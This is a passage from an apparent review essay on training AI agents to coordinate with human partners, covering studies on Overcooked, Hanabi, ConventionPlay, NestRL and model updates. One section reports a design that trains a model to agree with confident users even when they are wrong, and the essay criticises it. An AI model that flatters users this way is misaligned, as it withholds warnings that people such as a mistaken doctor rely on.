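Even a deliberate search for partner strategies can miss some that people use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that a CoMeDi pool contained no strategies that used tomatoes, and that agents trained with it did poorly with people. The paper's method, GAMMA, learns a model of partners from records of cooperation and uses it to generate new ones. If the records come from a pool without partners who use tomatoes, GAMMA has the same gap. The version that did best with real players used human data to decide which simulated partners to generate. This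 suggests that pools and human data work better together, with the pool providing many examples and the human data showing which conventions people use.

### Separating the task from the partner

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't need to relearn the whole game. A basketball player with new teammates still knows how to dribble, and only has to learn which hand signal means a pass. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, build this division into the agent. A task module g gives each action a probability based on the situation s, along with a summary z of the situation. A separate module hᵢ for each partner i uses that summary to give its own probabilities, and the agent multiplies the two:

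πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two players score only when they pull the same lever. When only the first lever earns points, the task module gives it nearly all the probability, whoever the partner is. When the second and fourth levers earn equal points, it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the module for a particular partner gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying the two modules' probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the agent pulls the second lever nine times in ten.

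To keep training from putting everything into one module, which it could otherwise do, Shih and colleagues penalise the difference between the task module's probabilities and the average of the agent's policies over all training partners. This average favours a single action when every partner requires it, and spreads probability over the actions that work with at least one partner when they differ. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, starts a new partner module and continues training, so it explores only sensible actions. This resembles the two levels in Hawkins and colleagues' model of human conversation.

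The method assumes that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about their choices in others. People are more consistent than that, and an agent that ignored this consistency would have to learn every habit separately. The agent must also know which partner it is with and keep training after they meet.

Other agents adapt during play without further training. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, combine a language model that plans with a small program that infers what the partner is doing. The program compares the partner's moves with those expected for each possible activity, such as fetching onions. When the moves contradict the program's current estimate, the agent interrupts its plan and makes a new one. Goel and colleagues added this interruption because language-model agents often detect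 that a partner has changed course but continue with their old plan.

### Varying the task instead of the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained only by self-play, but in many different environments, cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, and in environments they never saw in training. The paper disputes that self-play is what makes agents brittle partners, as researchers who train with varied partners generally assume.

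A plausible explanation is that an agent and its copy can memorise one routine in a single kitchen, such as a fixed sequence of steps around the pot. No fixed sequence works in thousands of kitchens, so the agent has to learn more general skills, such as keeping out of a partner's way, which are also useful with strangers.

Some conventions would probably survive this training. If always passing on the left works in every kitchen, varying the kitchens gives the agent no reason to learn anything else. Yang and colleagues, who used self-play across many kitchens as a starting point for their clones, warn that such agents are not guaranteed to cooperate well with people. Varying the task should help most when failures come from memorised routines, and least when they come from arbitrary choices that work equally well in every kitchen.

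### Partners that can also adapt

An agent trained as a best response to a pool of fixed partners learns to follow its partner's convention, even a poor one, because no partner in training could switch to a better one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues train an agent to find out whether its partner can switch. Their example is a new chef who could either fit in with how a kitchen already works or, if the other cooks have the skills, suggest a better division of labour.

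The researchers first train a group of agents in separate self-play runs, then pair every agent with every other. They record the results in a cross-play matrix, where Xᵢⱼ is the expected score of agents i and j together. Suppose two agents always play A, two always play B, and matching on A scores 1 while matching on B scores 0.5. The rows for the A players are 1, 1, 0, 0 and those for the B players are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. Agents with similar rows get similar results with the same partners, so a clustering program can group them by convention from the scores alone.

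In an alternative version, the researchers approximate the matrix as X ≈ ZWZᵀ. Each row of Z shows how strongly an agent belongs to each convention, and the diagonal matrix W contains the value of each convention. In the example, the two values in W would be 1 and 0.5.

Sorting the agents by convention also shows which conventions are rare or missing in the pool. In one test, self-play mostly produced the convention that was easiest to find by chance and rarely produced the others. When the researchers drew training partners equally from each convention, the resulting agent scored 40% more with test partners spread evenly across the conventions.

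In the next stage, the researchers train a set of adaptive partners, each as the best response to agents that use some of the conventions but not all. One might be able to follow A or C but not B. In the last stage, they train the final agent as the best response to a pool of these adaptive partners and the original fixed ones. The agent can't tell at first which kind it has met, so it learns to test its partner by trying a more valuable convention for a few rounds. If the partner follows, the agent steers it towards that convention; otherwise it goes along with the partner's.

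Testing whether a partner can switch to a better convention is more useful in longer games. Suppose the partner's current convention scores 0.5 points a round, a better one scores 1, and a probe takes k rounds in which nobody scores. If the partner can switch with probability c, probing in a game of T rounds has an expected score of (T − k)(0.5 + 0.5c), compared with 0.5T for following the current convention from the start. Probing is better when c is greater than k/(T − k). With a four-round probe in a 20-round game, c must be greater than 1/4. In an eight-round game, the same probe can't raise the expected score, even if the partner is certain to be able to switch.

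Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three tasks. In a matrix game, players choose one of eight actions for 20 rounds and score when their choices match. In a rendezvous task, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five methods, passing it back and forth and changing tools. The table gives the average score with each partner as a percentage of the best possible, in versions of the tasks where every convention has a different value. The ConventionPlay results are for its clustering version. The limited partners learned to follow some of the conventions. The hand-written partners are simple programs that can also switch conventions in some cases.

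| Task | Method | Fixed partners | Limited adaptive partners | Hand-written partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Fictitious Co-Play | 95% | 39% | 49% |
| Matrix game | ConventionPlay | 86% | 81% | 51% |
| Rendezvous | Fictitious Co-Play | 87% | 75% | 63% |
| Rendezvous | ConventionPlay | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| Task-Relay | Fictitious Co-Play | 53% | 18% | 28% |
| Task-Relay | ConventionPlay | 63% | 67% | 68% |

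ConventionPlay did far better than the other methods with the partners that had learned to adapt. The other methods did especially badly in Task-Relay, where two followers could each wait for the other to commit to an approach. Scores in that task varied widely between training runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

The loss from probing is clearest in the matrix game. With a partner fixed on the least valuable action, ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other methods matched the partner's action within three. Sriraman and colleagues describe the loss with fixed partners as modest, at 0–5% of the score. Measured against what each partner could have achieved, it was 9 percentage points in this game. The second figure is probably larger because the agent probes longest with partners who have a low-value convention, and these partners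 contribute little to an average of raw scores. People who can't change an inefficient habit would therefore bear most of the loss.

All the test partners were programs, and the tasks had at most eight conventions. The researchers supplied the number of conventions to the clustering program and assumed that each was equally common. People may have many overlapping habits that don't sort neatly into groups, and they may take longer than a few rounds to notice that a partner is suggesting a change.

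Some evidence suggests that steering can work with people. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained Overcooked agents to recognise which of several practice teams their current team played like, and rewarded them for steering play towards that of the higher-scoring teams. Thirty people, either alone or in pairs, played with a steering agent and with two agents trained for partner diversity. The steering agent had a statistically significant advantage in 4 of the 12 comparisons. In a kitchen where ingredients had to pass through several hands, people playing alone with it averaged 251 points, against 217 and 174 with the other agents.

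Both methods use the score to decide which convention is better. A person who cooks only tomatoes may have a reason that the score leaves out, and would see an agent's attempt to steer them towards onions as interference. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that their practice teams may also leave out the ways of cooperating that people would prefer.

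## The case for a steady partner that people can learn to predict

An agent that probes or steers its partner can annoy someone who only wants to cook. A simpler design is an agent that behaves the same way every time and leaves people to adjust. In the tangram experiments, people got used to new partners within a few rounds. People also change their wording when they talk to language models. Supporters of this design accept that such an agent is narrowly aligned, but argue that people need only a short time to learn what it will do and can then plan around it.

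### When both partners switch

Suppose an agent and a person start the A-or-B game on different letters. If both switch after every failure, they never match, like the two copying agents described earlier. If the agent keeps its letter instead, the pair loses only the first round, because the person switches to that letter and stays there. Two partners who both adapt can therefore do much worse than a pair in which only one adapts.

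The deadlock depends on how often each of them switches. Let a be the probability that the agent switches after a failure, and h the probability that the person does. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

q = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a) = h + a(1 − 2h).

If both partners switch half the time after a failure, q is 0.5, and a pair that starts mismatched loses two rounds on average (1/q). If both switch 90% of the time, q is only 0.18, and they lose between five and six rounds on average.

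The right-hand side of the equation also gives the agent's best rule. If the person switches more than half the time, 1 − 2h is negative, so the agent should stay where it is. If the person switches less than half the time, the agent should always switch. The table gives the expected number of matches in ten rounds for pairs that start mismatched.

| Agent's rule after a failure | Person always switches | Person never switches | Person switches half the time |
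|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Always switch | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Switch half the time, at random | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay after one failure, switch after the next | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The steady agent is an excellent partner for people who adapt but useless to people who don't. The patient agent in the bottom row does well with both. It would fail with a partner who has exactly the same patience, because both would stay, then both would switch, and they would never match.

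A rule about who does what removes this problem, as it did for Oberlin's telephone callers. A person and an agent could settle on which of them leads and which follows.

### An agent that learns to go first

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work with partners who adapt. They cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. Any training method therefore has to assume something about how partners adapt. *NestRL* assumes that partners reason one step less deeply than the agent.

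The researchers used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks choose among three salads without talking. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so the cooks have to choose the same one. Training had three stages:

1. The researchers designed fixed cooks by hand, which took no account of their partner.
2. They trained a set of adaptive agents with these fixed cooks. The adaptive agents learned to wait, and committed to a salad after the fixed cook in 85.5% of episodes.
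3. They trained the final agent with the adaptive agents. Since a waiting partner will follow whoever moves first, the final agent learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner then took up the same salad 84% of the time.

Agents that other methods had trained only for fixed partners succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% with adaptive partners they had never met. They often held back when their partner was also waiting, which led to deadlocks. When Biswas and colleagues retrained them with adaptive partners, they succeeded in 68% to 92% of episodes. The test partners had the same kind of training as the practice partners, so these results mostly concern partners who wait.

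Going first is risky if the partner can't follow. In another test, each partner could make only some of the salads. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for the rest. When the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to a salad the partner could make in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of those episodes ended in a delivery.

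The researchers also prove that this training can't produce private signals, provided that the hand-designed cooks use none and each stage stays frozen while the next one trains. The proof follows closely from their definition, which counts a convention as a private signal only if it fails with every other way of playing, so an agent that works well with a partner who uses no signals can't have one. The proof doesn't cover agents that learned together from scratch, which succeeded every time with their training partners but 18.75% of the time with partners from other runs.

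Twenty-five people then played with the NestRL agent and with PACE, the strongest of the other methods. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. They felt less time pressure with NestRL (4.92 compared with 6.64) and rated it as more adaptive (4.42 compared with 2.56). The adaptiveness rating is surprising because the agent's main habit in simulation was to go first. People may have credited it with adjustments they made themselves, although the agent also responded to what they did.

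### What people want from a Hanabi partner

A team's score doesn't measure how easy people find their partner to follow. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with an agent trained by other-play. The players didn't know which was which. Their scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot and found it easier to understand, more reliable and more trustworthy.

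Three people scored 24 points with the other-play agent in at least one game, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves they can't read. Players disagreed about which agent took more mental effort. Some found the other-play agent undemanding only because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

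Both agents in this experiment followed a fixed strategy, so it doesn't show that people prefer steady agents to adaptive ones. The agents differed in how easily people could interpret their moves. SmartBot uses common human conventions, some of which experienced players already knew. It had failed with the learning agents in *The Hanabi Challenge*, which didn't share its conventions. People may have liked SmartBot because its conventions were close to theirs, which supports training on human data as much as it supports steadiness.

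*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents, out of a set of eight. Players rated each agent on teamwork, mutual understanding, trust and predictability. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't reject learned agents as such, but the other-play agent still did poorly. One plausible reason for the difference is that off-belief learning starts from what a hint literally states, which people can follow without knowing a private code.

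The 2025 experiment also found that the team's score correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.20) once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. An agent's average score with unrelated programs did not correlate significantly with the ratings (0.05). Developers who rely on cross-play to choose a partner for people could therefore pick one that people dislike.

Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button to flag any move that looked questionable. When they flagged a card the agent had played, 43% of the time the agent already had enough information to rule the card out as unplayable.

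Players also gave higher ratings to agents with a more varied mix of actions (a correlation of 0.30). Siu and colleagues point out that people might want a repetitive partner in other tasks, such as manufacturing. In Hanabi, people seem to want moves that make sense to them, and those moves vary with the cards. All these correlations come from only eight agents, or seven without the random one, so some other trait of a few agents could explain them.

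### Updates that undo what people have learned

People can learn to predict an agent only if it stays the same for long enough, and developers often replace their models. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know to check those predictions.

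The researchers tested this with paid online workers who sorted objects as defective or not, with advice from a program called Marvin. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin tended to fail, for example on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead use a method that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and workers had to learn where Marvin failed in order to make money.

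Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some of the workers. These workers did better than before if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors of a new kind, they did worse than workers who still had the old version.

In the worst case, a worker knows exactly where the old version fails, and the update replaces all those errors with fewer new ones elsewhere. Before the update, the worker accepts the 80 right answers in every 100 objects and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Afterwards, the worker accepts the same 80 kinds of answer, but 15 of them are now wrong, so earnings fall to 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, a loss of 300 cents. Learning the new errors would raise earnings to 85 × 4 = 340 cents, which is 20 cents more than before the update.

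Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

Ordinary retraining can give a low compatibility score. Using hospital records, the researchers trained two models to predict deaths, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000. The second was better overall, but it failed on 60% of the cases that the first had got right. Developers can improve compatibility by penalizing errors more heavily on cases that the old version handled correctly. In the researchers' tests, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

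The experiment supports part of the case for steadiness, because people who have learned to predict a partner lose something when it changes without warning. Marvin's errors aren't conventions, though, since the workers gain nothing by matching them.

### Predictable partners that still adapt

"Steady" can mean that an agent follows the same rule from day to day, that its partner can predict what it will do, or that it never changes its convention to suit a partner. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others, though arguments for steady partners often treat them as the same.

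| Agent | Same rule over time | Partner can foresee its actions | Same convention with every partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A, and the partner has noticed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a private hint code from self-play, with a new partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copies the partner's last letter, and the partner knows this | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marvin, just after an update with new errors | No | No | Yes |

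The copying agent changes its letter whenever its partner does, but a partner who knows this rule can predict every move. To someone who doesn't, the agent may look erratic. Adaptability and predictability therefore conflict mainly when people can't tell why the agent changed. An agent that infers its partner's habits from hundreds of small cues does face this conflict, because it may adapt better than the copying agent, but nobody could state its rule in a sentence.

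Psychologists who study human teams also distinguish the two traits. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) draws on joint activity theory, an account of how people coordinate on shared tasks. The theory lists predictability and directability as separate features of a good partner. Directability means that a partner responds to guidance as conditions change.

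McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested both traits in Overcooked. They trained an agent with settings that encourage or discourage adding onions to the pot and delivering dishes. Each of 116 people played with three versions of the agent. In one, they chose the settings before each round. In another, they could see the settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden.

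People rated the agent as more predictable when they could see its fixed settings than when they couldn't. The difference was 1.76 points on a 21-step scale, after adjustment for the score. The researchers set both versions at random, so the information alone made the agent seem more predictable. Seeing the settings didn't significantly change how effective or enjoyable people found the agent.

Letting people choose the agent's settings raised its ratings for effectiveness by 1.55 points and for enjoyment by 1.39 points, compared with the version with hidden settings. People found the controllable agent about as predictable as the one with visible fixed settings, and most often chose it as their partner for a final round.

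Some players may have given up points for predictability. In three of the five kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that an agent with one main job is easier to predict. But each person played only a few rounds in each kitchen, so many may not have known which settings scored best.

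An agent can also adapt by a simple rule without any instructions. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. All five agents planned their catches with the same search program. The "Ignorant" agent ignored what the person was doing. The "Omit" agent followed one extra rule and left alone any target that the person had clicked on or would catch on the way to the clicked one.

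| Agent | Share of comparisons in which people preferred it, few targets | Same, many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |

Politeness lowered the team's score little, if at all. The Ignorant agent's teams scored slightly more when targets were scarce, and the Omit agent's teams scored slightly more when targets were plentiful, though the second difference wasn't significant. The extra rule also didn't make the agent harder to understand, since people gave similar ratings for how well they understood each of the five agents' intentions. Markers on the screen showed which target the agent was chasing, which probably helped.

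These results count against the view that people want a partner who never adjusts. People least liked the Ignorant agent, which adjusted to them least. They preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution to the team, which is hard to do if the other player ignores them.

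### Who bears the cost of adapting

The case for a steady partner also depends on people being able to adapt easily. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) found in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* that even a simple adjustment can be hard. Twenty people had to cook and serve a soup in Overcooked with a helper agent. In one condition they followed a fixed plan, and in the other they chose their own strategy and could adapt to the helper.

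With the fixed plan, everyone finished the task, in 46 seconds on average. Without it, people took 93 seconds and reported more mental effort and frustration. Only six of the 20 adapted to the helper by taking a bowl from the passing station, and two of those finished. All ten people who ignored the helper and fetched a bowl from their own dispenser finished.

The people in this experiment found it demanding to adapt to an agent. If anything, this is a reason to have the agent do more of the adapting, and Bhambri and colleagues criticise other training methods for leaving that burden to people. The result doesn't show that an agent that adapts to people is demanding to work with. The comparison is also flawed because the fixed plan spared people from choosing a strategy, so some of the extra effort may have come from making decisions rather than from adapting.

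The burden may fade as people get used to an agent, but researchers have little evidence on this. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that few examined how teams improve over the long term.

If everyone who uses a steady agent meets the same conventions, people can also teach them to each other, much as players on hanab.live learn the H-Group conventions together. Experiments with one person at a time can't measure this advantage. People have less to pass on when an agent adapts separately to each of them. But the burden of adapting to a steady agent falls mostly on people whose habits are furthest from the agent's and on those who find it hard to change.

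### Which behaviour should stay fixed

Some behaviour shouldn't depend on the partner. Few people would want an agent that was honest only with those who could check its answers, or one that dropped its safety limits for anyone who asked often enough. A safety failure with one user can also harm people who never used the agent.

When an agent gives advice, honesty can conflict with adapting to people. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they take the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. In this model, an AI that contradicts people more often when they feel confident is less likely to have its advice taken when they need help.

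The researchers' solution is to train two models and switch between them. One learns to agree with people where they are confident, and the other learns to be right where they are unsure. Suppose people get half of the unsure cases right by themselves, and a single model gets 90% of them right but agrees with people in only 70% of confident cases. The team then gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the unsure cases right. If a second model handles the confident cases and agrees with people in 95% of them, the team gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 88% of the unsure cases right.

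In tests, switching raised the team's accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and by up to 6% over a single model trained for the team's accuracy. But the tests used simulations and records of people's accuracy and confidence, not live partners, so nobody could notice the switching and trust the AI less because of it. The researchers' formula for trust also leaves out that possibility.

The switching also raises a problem of honesty, because a model trained to agree with confident people will agree with them even when they are wrong. In the researchers' calculation, this does no harm because confident people ignore the advice anyway. In practice, a doctor who is confidently wrong might listen to a warning, but the model would agree with the doctor instead of giving one.

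This is a good argument for keeping honesty fixed, but it doesn't extend to wording, timing or the division of labour. Lewis distinguishes dominant choices, which make sense whatever others do, from conventions. Honesty and safety limits are dominant choices. Conventions include whether an agent calls a figure "the skater" or "the dancer", how long it waits before it speaks, and whether it fetches the onions or the dishes. An agent can adapt all of these to its partner while keeping its honesty and safety limits fixed.

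Keeping a principle fixed can even require an agent to change its conventions. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 a Hanabi hint that was literally true, but it misled GPT-5.2, which expected hints to follow a human convention. To avoid misleading its partners, an agent has to consider how each will interpret what it says. The same applies when it gives a safety warning, because the warning protects only those who recognise it as one.

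The boundary between principle and style isn't always clear. People disagree about whether a polite exaggeration is a lie or a convention everybody sees through, and about how bluntly to deliver bad news. Training examples usually combine a principle with a style, so a developer who trains a model to be honest may also train it to be as blunt as one group prefers. Examples that express the same honest answer in several styles might help the model learn the principle without tying it to one style.

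## How well trained agents score with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Researchers can test the four views by counting the points an agent loses when its partner is a person or a program that imitates one. Agents trained by plain self-play lose many points in both Overcooked and Hanabi. In Overcooked it is hard to tell why, because the agent may fail when a person follows another convention or leads it into a position it has never practised. Conventions clearly matter in Hanabi, but the largest comparison uses programs that imitate a single community of players.

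### Early Overcooked experiments with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built five small kitchens that make different demands on the cooks. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a ring without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, they do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.

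People then played rounds of 400 time steps with agents trained in several ways. In most kitchens, the agent trained with a clone of human players scored higher than the self-play agent, and in some the difference was statistically significant. The clone predicted real people's moves much less accurately than the human proxy's, so even a poor model of people was useful in training. Planning every move with such a model was riskier. In simulations, a planner with an exact model of its partner did well, but one with a slightly wrong model could get stuck and score very little.

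Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online to test Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of separately trained partners. Each participant played with agents from every training method, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every two rounds, participants said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent and the agent trained with a model that imitates human play, and people preferred it to both.

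It also beat agents that had trained together as a group. Agents in such a group score higher when they match, so they tend to play alike, and training with a large group can be little better than self-play.

### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar positions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) conclude that failures with new partners in the old kitchens come largely from poor state coverage, meaning that the agent has practised in too few of the positions it could meet. They dispute the apparent explanation for the results above, that self-play agents fail because people's conventions differ from theirs. For example, a self-play agent in the ring-shaped kitchen may never have seen a cook standing still in front of the onions. It could freeze when a person does this, even if the two agree on which way to walk.

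This would explain why Fictitious Co-Play worked so much better when the training pool included unskilled partners. They have no competing convention for the agent to learn, but they do lead it into unusual situations.

Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*. They swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired each agent with a copy of itself. Agents trained with a human clone averaged 10.6 points and Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 8.7, both less than one soup per round. An agent shares all its conventions with its copy, so a clash of conventions can't explain these scores.

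Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues got much better results by dividing the agent into two modules. A manager module chooses the next job, such as fetching an onion, and a worker module carries it out. In the altered kitchens, these agents averaged 112 and 127 points, depending on their training partners. In two experiments with human partners, with 47 and 24 participants, they scored at least 18% more than ordinary agents trained with the same kind of partners, and people found them easier to understand. Poor scores that seem to come from a lack of varied training partners may therefore come partly from a lack of general skill at the game.

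Conventions matter somewhat in the old Overcooked kitchens. Sarkar and colleagues analysed 5,000 situations that their agent met while playing with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. In 2,349 of them, one convention from the agent's training was more likely than all the others combined. In the rest, no convention stood out, so the agent could not have gained much from identifying the person's convention.

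To test conventions more directly, Gessler and colleagues added chance events and information that only one cook has to Overcooked. If only one cook can see which soup to make, the pair needs a way to signal it, and practising in every possible position doesn't establish what a signal means. They confirmed that such practice wasn't enough for good coordination in the new version. Some of its tasks require partners to develop a signalling system while they play, and the researchers argue that these tasks need new methods that can adapt during a game.

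### A comparison with forty people

Researchers have continued to use the old kitchens since *OvercookedV2* appeared in 2025. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them to test a new way to produce varied partners. Their method picks a state of the game, such as a cook standing on a certain square, and penalises the practice partner for approaching it. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way. Blocking different states produces partners with different habits. The final agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

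Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, and a partner that avoids them can't do the job. The program therefore estimates how much a partner's expected score drops when it blocks a state s, written ΔV(s), and chooses states with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−β ΔV(s)).

Training starts with β = 0, which makes every state equally likely. As β rises to 1, the program chooses states with high penalties less often. At β = 1, it chooses a state about one seventh as often as one whose penalty is 2 points lower.

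The table gives average scores when each agent played with partners from other training runs of the same method. For self-play, it also gives the agent's score with a copy of itself.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, other runs | Fictitious Co-Play, other runs | State blocking, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
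| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

The self-play agents look much more brittle in some kitchens than in others, so an average over all five would hide the differences. They lost 95% of their score in Forced Coordination but only a quarter in Cramped Room. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup without help, they scored 500 with copies of themselves and 499 with agents from other runs.

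Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play 35 one-minute rounds each, covering seven methods in all five kitchens. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen, collided with people least often per soup delivered, and received participants' highest ratings for coordination.

This is good evidence that training with varied partners helps agents work with real people, but it doesn't show why. A partner that avoids a square both follows a different habit and leads the agent into new positions, and either could explain the benefit. The researchers also tuned their method separately for each kitchen, which probably gave it some advantage over the other methods. People had little time to learn a consistent agent's habits, because each pairing in a kitchen lasted only a minute.

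A second task in the same paper isolates conventions better. Four agents start in the centre of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. In this test, which involved no people, self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to only 236, while state blocking raised it to 957. Fictitious Co-Play thus recovered much of the loss in the kitchens but little of it in this task, where many conventions work equally well.

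### How the Hanabi challenge tests an agent

Hanabi is a better test of the original question than Overcooked because its players rely on conventions to give their hints extra meaning. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which pairs agents with human proxies. They trained the proxies to imitate play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits.

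The improvement mattered most in three-player games. Three clones playing together lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games, depending on the clone, while the finished proxies lost all theirs in at most 0.34%.

The researchers checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people. In two-player games that the proxies had not seen, the person's move was among the four moves the proxy rated most likely 95% of the time. When hints were available, people gave one on 47% of their turns and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies and people also had about the same amount of information about the cards they played. When the researchers paired the proxies with the original clones, the pairs tended either to do very well or to lose everything, which suggests that they shared conventions but that the clones still made fatal mistakes.

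Developers can't download the proxies, so they can't tune an agent to exploit the proxies' flaws. They must register in advance for a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. Of the games between people, they may train only on the 3,079 that are published. All of these ended with at least 13 points, so they give an agent no examples of how people recover from a disaster, or fail to.

### What the Hanabi scores mean for each view

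The table gives the first results. A team that loses all its lives scores zero, which is why some methods have a much higher median than mean. The methods in the last two rows are included for comparison and don't follow the limit on human data.

| Agent playing with the proxies | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
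| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| *The proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |
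| *Best response to a clone of all the games* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |

Plain self-play scores 12.6 points less than the proxies score together. Off-belief learning closes 86% of this gap, the best response to a clone 73%, and Fictitious Co-Play and other-play about 30% each. These percentages compare complete systems, which also differ in their networks and amount of training. The researchers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent and one self-play agent, so another run of either could score differently.

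The self-play result supports the critics who expect single-mode training to make brittle partners. But the top-scoring agent in the table also follows one policy with everybody, and it was trained without any human games. Evidently, an agent doesn't need practice with many partners to work with this community, provided its single policy has sensible conventions.

The result also does not show that an agent should have no conventions. Level 4 starts from literal hints but adds several layers of inference about why a partner chose a hint. Other-play only stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels such as colours, and it did far worse. Its median score was 19 but its mean was 13.91, which suggests that it usually played well but often scored zero. If its other games averaged 20 points, it scored zero in about three games out of ten.

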